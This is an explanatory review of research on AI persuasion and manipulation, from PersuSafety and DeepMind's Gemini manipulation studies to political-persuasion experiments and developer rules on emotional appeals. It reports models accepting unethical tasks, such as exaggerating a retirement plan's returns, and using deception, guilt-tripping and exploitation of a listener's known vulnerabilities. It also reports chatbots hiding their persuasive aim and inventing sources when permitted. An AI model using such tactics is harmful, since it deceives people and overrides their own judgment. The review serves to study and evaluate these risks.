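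### A model that refused most tasks but scored high on the rest

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) measured refusals and persuasive tactics separately. Its test, PersuSafety, covered eight models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

OpenAI's o1 drafted the tasks, and people discarded the implausible ones. That left 472 tasks with unethical goals, such as selling a retirement plan by exaggerating its returns, and 100 with ethically neutral goals. Each model then tried to persuade a listener, played by GPT-4o, in a conversation of up to 15 turns.

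People checked whether the model had refused. A refusal counted only if the model acknowledged the ethical problem, clearly declined and kept declining throughout the conversation. If the model went ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its use of each of 15 unethical strategies as 0 (absent), 1 (ambiguous) or 2 (clearly present).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral 7B accepted most of them. Qwen2.5 7B refused more than either GPT-4o model, so the commercial models were not always more cautious. Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common strategies for most models. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best refusal record, it scored high for unethical strategies in the tasks it accepted.

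On the neutral tasks, Liu and colleagues compared conversations in which the persuader did or didn't know the listener's vulnerabilities, such as a fear of letting others down. The scores rose when it did:

| Model and strategy | Vulnerabilities hidden | Vulnerabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
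| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that current safety training may teach models to refuse unethical tasks without teaching them to respect ethical limits once they have accepted one. Their results are also consistent with other explanations.

### Could the choice of tasks explain it?

Each model's score covers only the unethical tasks it accepted, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score comes from a much smaller and probably unusual set. If it refused the worst tasks and still scored high on the milder ones, the comparison understates how manipulative it was. It may instead have refused more of the financial scams and accepted more tasks about family and friends, where guilt and fear are the obvious tools, in which case the comparison could overstate how manipulative it was.

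Models can also differ in whether they refuse a task or make only a weak attempt at it, and this affects their average manipulation scores. Suppose two models each score 1.5 on 30 of 100 tasks. One refuses the other 70, while the second attempts them weakly and scores 0.5 on each. If refusals are excluded, the first model averages 1.5 and the second 0.8, so the first looks almost twice as manipulative. If refusals count as zero, the first model's average falls to 0.45 and it looks less manipulative than the second.

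All eight models received the same 472 tasks, and the code and data are public, so someone could repeat the comparison on the tasks that every model accepted. Until someone does, the high score is only weak evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued less ethically than the others.

This objection applies less to the neutral tasks, because models have little reason to refuse them, although Liu and colleagues don't report how often models refused. The rise when vulnerabilities were known is also measured within each model, which removes most differences between models.

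However, that rise could simply result from the prompt, which gave the persuader a list of strategies and told it to choose among them according to the listener's weaknesses. A model that knew those weaknesses and followed the instruction would score higher, so the result partly measures how well the model follows instructions. For the same reason, none of the scores describes a default style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most persuasive of the four models whose persuasiveness Liu and colleagues compared, may have scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B because it was better at following the prompt.

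### Could the judge explain it?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged its own conversations as well as the other models'. If it favoured itself, as judges often do when ranking answers, its true score would be even higher than the reported one. But it may also have recognised its own tactics more easily, which would raise its reported score.

The judge was instructed to be strict and not to miss any unethical strategy, which probably raised all the scores. Averages on a 0-to-2 scale are also ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.29 could mean that about two thirds of its conversations clearly contained a manipulative emotional appeal, or that most of them were borderline.

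Human reviewers confirmed 92.6 per cent of the judge's scores, but they could see the scores they were checking, and people tend to accept a plausible answer more readily than they would reach it on their own. The figure also combines all 15 strategies, including the rarely used ones. There is no separate figure for each model, so a bias towards Claude could have gone unnoticed. Using a judge from outside the eight models would test for this bias more convincingly.

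The eight models also differ in size, training data and every stage of post-training, so PersuSafety can't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. Its results do give good reason not to infer a model's style from its refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious about accepting tasks, but on neutral tasks it scored nearly three times as high as Llama 3.1 8B for manipulative emotional appeals.

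### What developers' rules allow

Developers publish rules that describe the behaviour they are aiming for, but the main ones don't ban emotional appeals. If they did, a low rate of such appeals might at least suggest that a model was following the rules.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change someone's mind by appealing to emotion if the appeal is "accurate and relevant", but not by using techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. By that standard, Claude could encourage a reader to fit a smoke alarm by asking them to imagine waking in thick smoke, because the danger is real and relevant to the decision.

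In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply say that nothing could have been done, since that may be false. It could say that things are clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. A scorer might well label that answer an emotional appeal, though Anthropic offers it as an example of how to be honest.

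These honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, both the user and Claude know that it may not express Claude's own view, so the rules on manipulation don't apply to it directly. Whether Claude should write the essay depends on Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. Any effect of the honesty rules should therefore be easier to find in ordinary advice than in the persuasive essays that most studies collect.

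In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red-line principles, including the ban on using models for manipulation, are unchanged.

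Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's guidance for when a model expects a user to regret a decision. Before someone sends an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A reminder about regret appeals to a feeling, so OpenAI also allows some emotional appeals.

Some safety rules call for emotional language. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should tell a user at risk of self-harm that they are not alone and that people care. Training on that rule should make a model warmer in such conversations, which could raise its rate of emotional appeals on any prompt set that includes mental health.

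Changes to style rules could have effects that look like those of safety training. OpenAI's October update dropped much of its detailed style guidance, and Mowshowitz reports that it removed references to kindness and shortened a section on loving humanity. If later models are less warm, this update is a possible cause, though it has little to do with preventing manipulation.

### How well models follow the rules

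In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. It also says that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules.

OpenAI's own measurements show that its models do not always follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the spec. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. The prompts covered 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the overall score is very weak evidence of compliance with any one rule. Guo and Wolfe give no figure for manipulation.

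*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found that a model's overall compliance with its developer's rules can hide a weakness in avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent overall but scored lower on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution, but the two averages can't be compared directly because each developer wrote different rules.

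*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one condition, the model was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, its instructions did not mention tactics and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

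Gemini 3 Pro behaved manipulatively when it was instructed to. The results differed between the three subjects and between countries, so a finding about health conversations in one country may not hold for finance, or for health conversations in another country.

The condition that named no tactics is closer to a default than anything in PersuSafety, but the model still had a secret goal, unlike a model answering an ordinary question. The control group read information cards instead of talking to a model, so the experiment didn't measure a rate for Gemini 3 Pro without a goal. The experiment also tested only that model, and can't show how much safety training contributed.

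A count of manipulative cues also doesn't measure how often a model uses emotional appeals. Akbulut and colleagues build on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, under which a misleading statistic can be manipulative without arousing any feeling. The EU's AI Act uses a different test, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

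### Is a low rate a sign of safety training?

A low rate of emotional appeals is poor evidence of safety training. Refusals can lower the rate without changing the model's style, and dry topics or raters who prefer examples can also lower it. In the advice audit, Claude Sonnet 4 favored logic and evidence, which is consistent with Anthropic's rules, but preference tuning for thorough answers could also have caused this.

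A high rate of emotional appeals could come from a model that comforts people in distress, as OpenAI's rules require, or from one that frightens people into buying things they don't need, so it doesn't show that safety training is missing.

A better test would measure whether safety fine-tuning changes the kind of emotional appeal a model makes. Researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with the safety examples and one without. On requests that both copies answer, human coders would mark whether the feeling in each emotional appeal suits the facts. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage would be less informative, because developers can mix safety examples into several stages.

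If safety training works as Anthropic intends, the copy with the safety examples should less often use guilt to get a widowed parent's savings or exaggerate a tiny medical risk. It should still describe a house filling with smoke, so the total number of emotional appeals might hardly change.

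## Whether a model's style predicts how far it moves people

To test whether style predicts persuasion, researchers need to measure both in the same conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le did this for four models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026. The models differed in how far they moved people, but their use of evidence, moral appeals and rapport explained little of the difference.

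### Two experiments on wages and tuition fees

The 19,145 participants in the two experiments considered one of two US policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. Some talked, usually for about seven turns, to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most of the others watched an unrelated video as a placebo. Everyone then rated the policy on a five-point scale.

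Study 1, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On tuition fees, all four moved people further than a campaign video did. Study 2, in November 2025, tested Grok 4 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This time the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

Half the chatbots in each study had a plain prompt, with instructions to persuade the user but no suggestion of how. The other half had an information prompt, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence. The table gives the effects in Study 2, with standard errors in brackets. An effect of 0.187 means the share of people on the chatbot's side was about 19 percentage points higher than in the placebo group.

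| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 (0.051) | 0.174 (0.054) | 0.203 (0.052) |
| GPT-5 | 0.156 (0.029) | 0.204 (0.040) | 0.110 (0.029) |
| Gemini 3 | 0.147 (0.042) | 0.159 (0.047) | 0.136 (0.037) |
| Grok 4 | 0.118 (0.030) | 0.104 (0.023) | 0.137 (0.040) |

Chen, Kalla and Le describe the overall ranking as stable, but the evidence is stronger for Grok's last place than for Claude's first. The standard errors are large mainly because every model did much better on some combinations of issue and side than on others, so it helps to compare the models within each of the four combinations. Grok came last in all four. If the models were equally persuasive, the same model would come last every time only about one time in 64. Claude came first in three of the four. But on the full five-point scale it led in only two, and its overall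 lead over GPT-5 shrank to almost nothing (0.576 against 0.563).

The overall ranking also mixes the two prompts. Under the plain prompt, which comes closer to showing a default style, GPT-5 came first.

A ranking based on two policies may not hold for other tasks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares fifteen models on nine automated persuasion tests, most of which used other models as listeners or judges. Seven models came first on at least one test, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them.

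### Finding strategies in the transcripts

Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5 mini suggest a list of persuasive techniques after reading conversations from Study 2, whereas most studies of persuasive style start from a fixed list. They gave the model ten conversations from each of two conditions, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 with the information prompt, and asked for three likely causes of the difference in persuasion. After repeating this with several batches, they asked which causes kept recurring. Five such comparisons, none involving Gemini, led to ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive and central).

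This method can find strategies that Aristotle's three appeals leave out, such as offering a compromise. But the researchers told GPT-5 mini how persuasive each condition had been, and a model that knows the result can probably find a plausible reason for it in almost any transcript. They then looked for links between the strategies and persuasion in the same conversations. It would have been safer to find the strategies in one half of the conversations and test them in the other.

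GPT-5.2's ratings were more reliable for some features than for others. A research assistant checked 100 conversations, and agreement with GPT-5.2 (weighted kappa) was 0.94 for calls to action, 0.90 for sources and numbers, 0.66 for rapport, 0.58 for moral appeals and 0.22 for hedging. GPT-5.2 also comes from the same developer as one of the four models it rated.

### The four models' styles under the plain prompt

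The table shows the average ratings for seven of the ten strategies when the prompt left the choice of appeals open:

| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | 2.26 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 3.38 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 3.43 | 3.25 | 2.57 | 3.53 |
| Questions about the user | 3.83 | 4.04 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
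| Alternatives and compromises | 1.85 | 4.37 | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| Argumentative framing | 3.64 | 3.13 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| Calls to action | 1.33 | 1.81 | 1.03 | 1.23 |

All four models scored higher for moral appeals than for evidence. This is consistent with the finding that models mostly use logical appeals in ordinary advice, because the evidence rating covers only statistics and named sources. An explanation of how higher wages affect hiring would score 1 if it contained neither. Rapport and moral appeals overlap with emotional appeals, but a chatbot can appeal to fairness without stirring much emotion.

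A model's ratings for evidence, morals and rapport don't seem to determine how persuasive it is. Claude had the highest ratings for evidence and morals. Grok was close to Claude on all three strategies, yet its effect under the plain prompt was 0.104, compared with 0.174 for Claude. Gemini had the lowest ratings for evidence and rapport, but its effect was close to Claude's.

GPT-5 stood out instead for offering far more compromises, such as phasing in a wage increase or setting different minimums by region. It also asked more questions, challenged people less, and wrote the most, with a median of 1,096 words per conversation across both prompts, compared with 562 to 769 for the others. Any of these habits might explain why it came first under the plain prompt, but a comparison of four models can't show which one does.

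### Why more information did not always help

Under the information prompt, Claude's persuasive effect rose from 0.174 to 0.203 and Grok's from 0.104 to 0.137, while GPT-5's fell from 0.204 to 0.110. Both gains are small relative to their standard errors. The evidence for GPT-5's fall is stronger because it occurred on both issues and both sides. In Study 1, the information prompt also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from 0.171 to 0.127.

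These results conflict with the earlier UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the same information prompt was the most persuasive of eight. Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the difference could come from the models tested. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the prompt backfires with GPT-5, and two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were most persuasive with it in the UK experiments.

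Lin and colleagues found that chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence, as PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports. Chen, Kalla and Le, who discuss this study, point out that this restriction might also make a chatbot worse in other ways. Even if it doesn't, the two findings are compatible, because a chatbot may need some evidence to be believed but gain little from adding more.

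The wording of the prompts suggests another explanation. The information prompt asked for more than information: it gave the chatbot the role of a canvasser, told it to hide its aim of persuading, and told it to build a logical case instead of using emotional appeals. The plain prompt asked for concise replies, while the information prompt did not. The ratings show how much else changed along with the evidence:

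| Strategy | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information | Claude, plain | Claude, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and numbers | 1.76 | 4.83 | 2.26 | 4.57 |
| Questions about the user | 4.04 | 2.81 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Rapport | 3.25 | 2.69 | 3.43 | 3.22 |
| Morals and values | 3.03 | 2.16 | 3.38 | 2.59 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |

Both models gave much more evidence and made fewer moral appeals, but GPT-5's questions and rapport-building dropped far more than Claude's. If those habits had been helping GPT-5 persuade people, the extra evidence may not have made up for the drop. The survey's 500-second limit on each conversation may also have mattered, because longer, denser messages leave less time to reply.

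More recent experiments support the idea that the quantity of information matters, at least in long messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the information prompt to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first study, the models moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters. In a second study, the models led debaters who had practised against them by 4.1 points, but the lead fell to zero when the models had to write at the debaters' length and speed, about 51 words every 92 seconds.

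The limit left less room for stories, questions and sympathy as well as facts, so we can't tell from it which of these had given the models their advantage. The effect of the debaters' practice is also hard to interpret. After practising, they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. In the earlier UK experiments, each extra claim was associated with only 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the debaters would have gained about half a point, too little for the study to detect.

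### Calls to action and receptive listeners

Chen, Kalla and Le also tested whether people moved further in conversations that used more of a strategy. The figures below show how much more attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side, on the five-point scale, for each extra point in a strategy's rating:

| Strategy | Association with attitude change |
|---|---|
| Calls to action | 0.379 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 0.121 |
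| Appeals to morals and values | 0.043 |
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | 0.007 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | −0.117 |
| Argumentative framing | −0.334 |

The figure for sources and numbers is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Most of the figures change little when the comparison covers only conversations with the same model and prompt, so they must reflect something else that varies between conversations, possibly the listener.

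If a participant comes to agree by the third message, the chatbot has no more objections to answer and can move on to suggesting petitions and phone calls. In one transcript, a chatbot arguing against lower tuition fees said it was glad that they agreed, then urged the participant to contact their representatives. A participant who keeps objecting is more likely to draw rebuttals, which raise the rating for argumentative framing. The two largest associations could therefore appear even if calls to action and rebuttals changed nobody's mind.

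These figures could mislead because the researchers fitted each strategy separately. The predictions can't be added together, and finding one that matches the observed change proves little. From the plain prompt to the information prompt, for example, GPT-5's rating for calls to action fell by 0.61. Multiplying that drop by 0.379 gives a rough predicted loss of 0.23 points on the five-point scale, almost exactly the actual loss of 0.24. But GPT-5's rating for argumentative framing also fell, by 0.52, and the same method predicts a gain of 0.17 from that.

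Sceptical listeners could also hide a real effect of evidence. If they ask for sources more often, conversations with many sources will include more people who are hard to persuade. In addition, nearly all conversations under the information prompt scored high for evidence, which left little variation to correlate with attitudes.

To test whether calls to action work, researchers could instruct a randomly chosen half of the chatbots to end by suggesting that the participant contact a representative, whatever the participant had said. Receptive people would then be equally common in both groups, so a difference in attitudes would have to come from the instruction. The researchers would still need to check the transcripts, because an instruction about one strategy can change several others, as the information prompt did.

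### Experiments that assigned the style

An early comparison of assigned styles came from Anthropic in April 2024, in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. Five Claude models, the newest of which was Claude 3 Opus, wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on less polarised issues, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Each model wrote with four prompts:

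- a compelling case for someone who was undecided or opposed
- an expert's argument that mixed logos, pathos and ethos
- a logical argument
- a deceptive argument, with permission to invent facts and sources

Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, and the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. However, no prompt asked for emotion alone, and the expert prompt also asked for logical appeals, so its weaker result doesn't show that emotional appeals are ineffective. The success of invented evidence suggests that readers responded to the appearance of evidence without checking it, although invented information gave no significant advantage in the later UK conversations.

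Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared the language of Claude 3 Opus's arguments with that of human arguments from the same data, which had been about equally persuasive. Opus used more moral words (an average score of 12.09 against 9.91) and sentences that were harder to read, but the sentiment scores were almost identical (1.00 against 0.98). The word "suffering" appeared far more often in Opus's arguments, and "love" appeared more often in the human ones.

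Every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, presumably because the data list each argument once for each of its three readers. Counting an argument three times makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The difference in moral language would still be clear if the intervals were wider by a factor of the square root of three.

The sentiment result is less informative because the scoring adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones. An argument full of both hope and fear can score the same as a dry one, so equal scores don't show that Opus and the human writers were equally emotional. Moral language doesn't explain which prompts worked best, because under all four prompts Opus used more of it than people did. Carrasco-Farré warns that the comparison can't show what caused the persuasion.

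Other research had found that counterevidence persuades better than psychological appeals, and Carrasco-Farré wondered whether this was because participants in that research knew they were talking to an AI. That explanation now seems less likely, because *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* later found no sign that a chatbot became less persuasive when researchers presented it as a human expert.

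In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed conspiracy beliefs with GPT-4 under eight conditions. GPT-4 failed to reduce belief in only one of them, where it had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. Evidence may matter more for conspiracy beliefs than in a debate about tuition fees, because facts can contradict a conspiracy theory's claims, while a view on fees may depend on what someone considers fair.

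The evidence on emotion is more mixed. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. This is closer to a direct test than Anthropic's, because the reasons stay roughly the same. The change usually didn't affect how convincing people found the argument. When it did, more emotion helped more often than it hurt, especially in political debates. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants rated personal stories the most persuasive of a model's strategies and found half of the stories persuasive. Both studies measured what people found convincing, which may differ from what changed their minds.

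Moore and colleagues measured how people's beliefs changed in conversations with GPT-5. Among 32 people, rational and emotional appeals had no clear link with how far beliefs moved, while credibility appeals were associated with less movement. However, the estimates for rational and credibility appeals were nearly the same (−0.091 and −0.097), so the contrast between them is weak. An analysis of 750 earlier debates gave the same pattern. But when the researchers grouped 84 people by how their beliefs changed over the conversation, the group that moved more had heard more emotional appeals. Nobody assigned the appeals at random, so how receptive people were could also have affected these results.

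Differences in style can also have little effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues assigned people to a generic message, a message tailored to them, or an interactive conversation meant to make them think harder. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

None of these experiments tests whether one model persuades more than another because of its default style. To test this, researchers could have Claude and GPT-5 each argue in their own default style and in a close copy of the other's, using the same facts at about the same length, and randomly assign participants to the four versions. If each model became as persuasive as the other had been when it copied the other's style, style would explain the difference between them. If each model stayed as persuasive as before,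 the cause would have to be something else, such as how well it answers objections.
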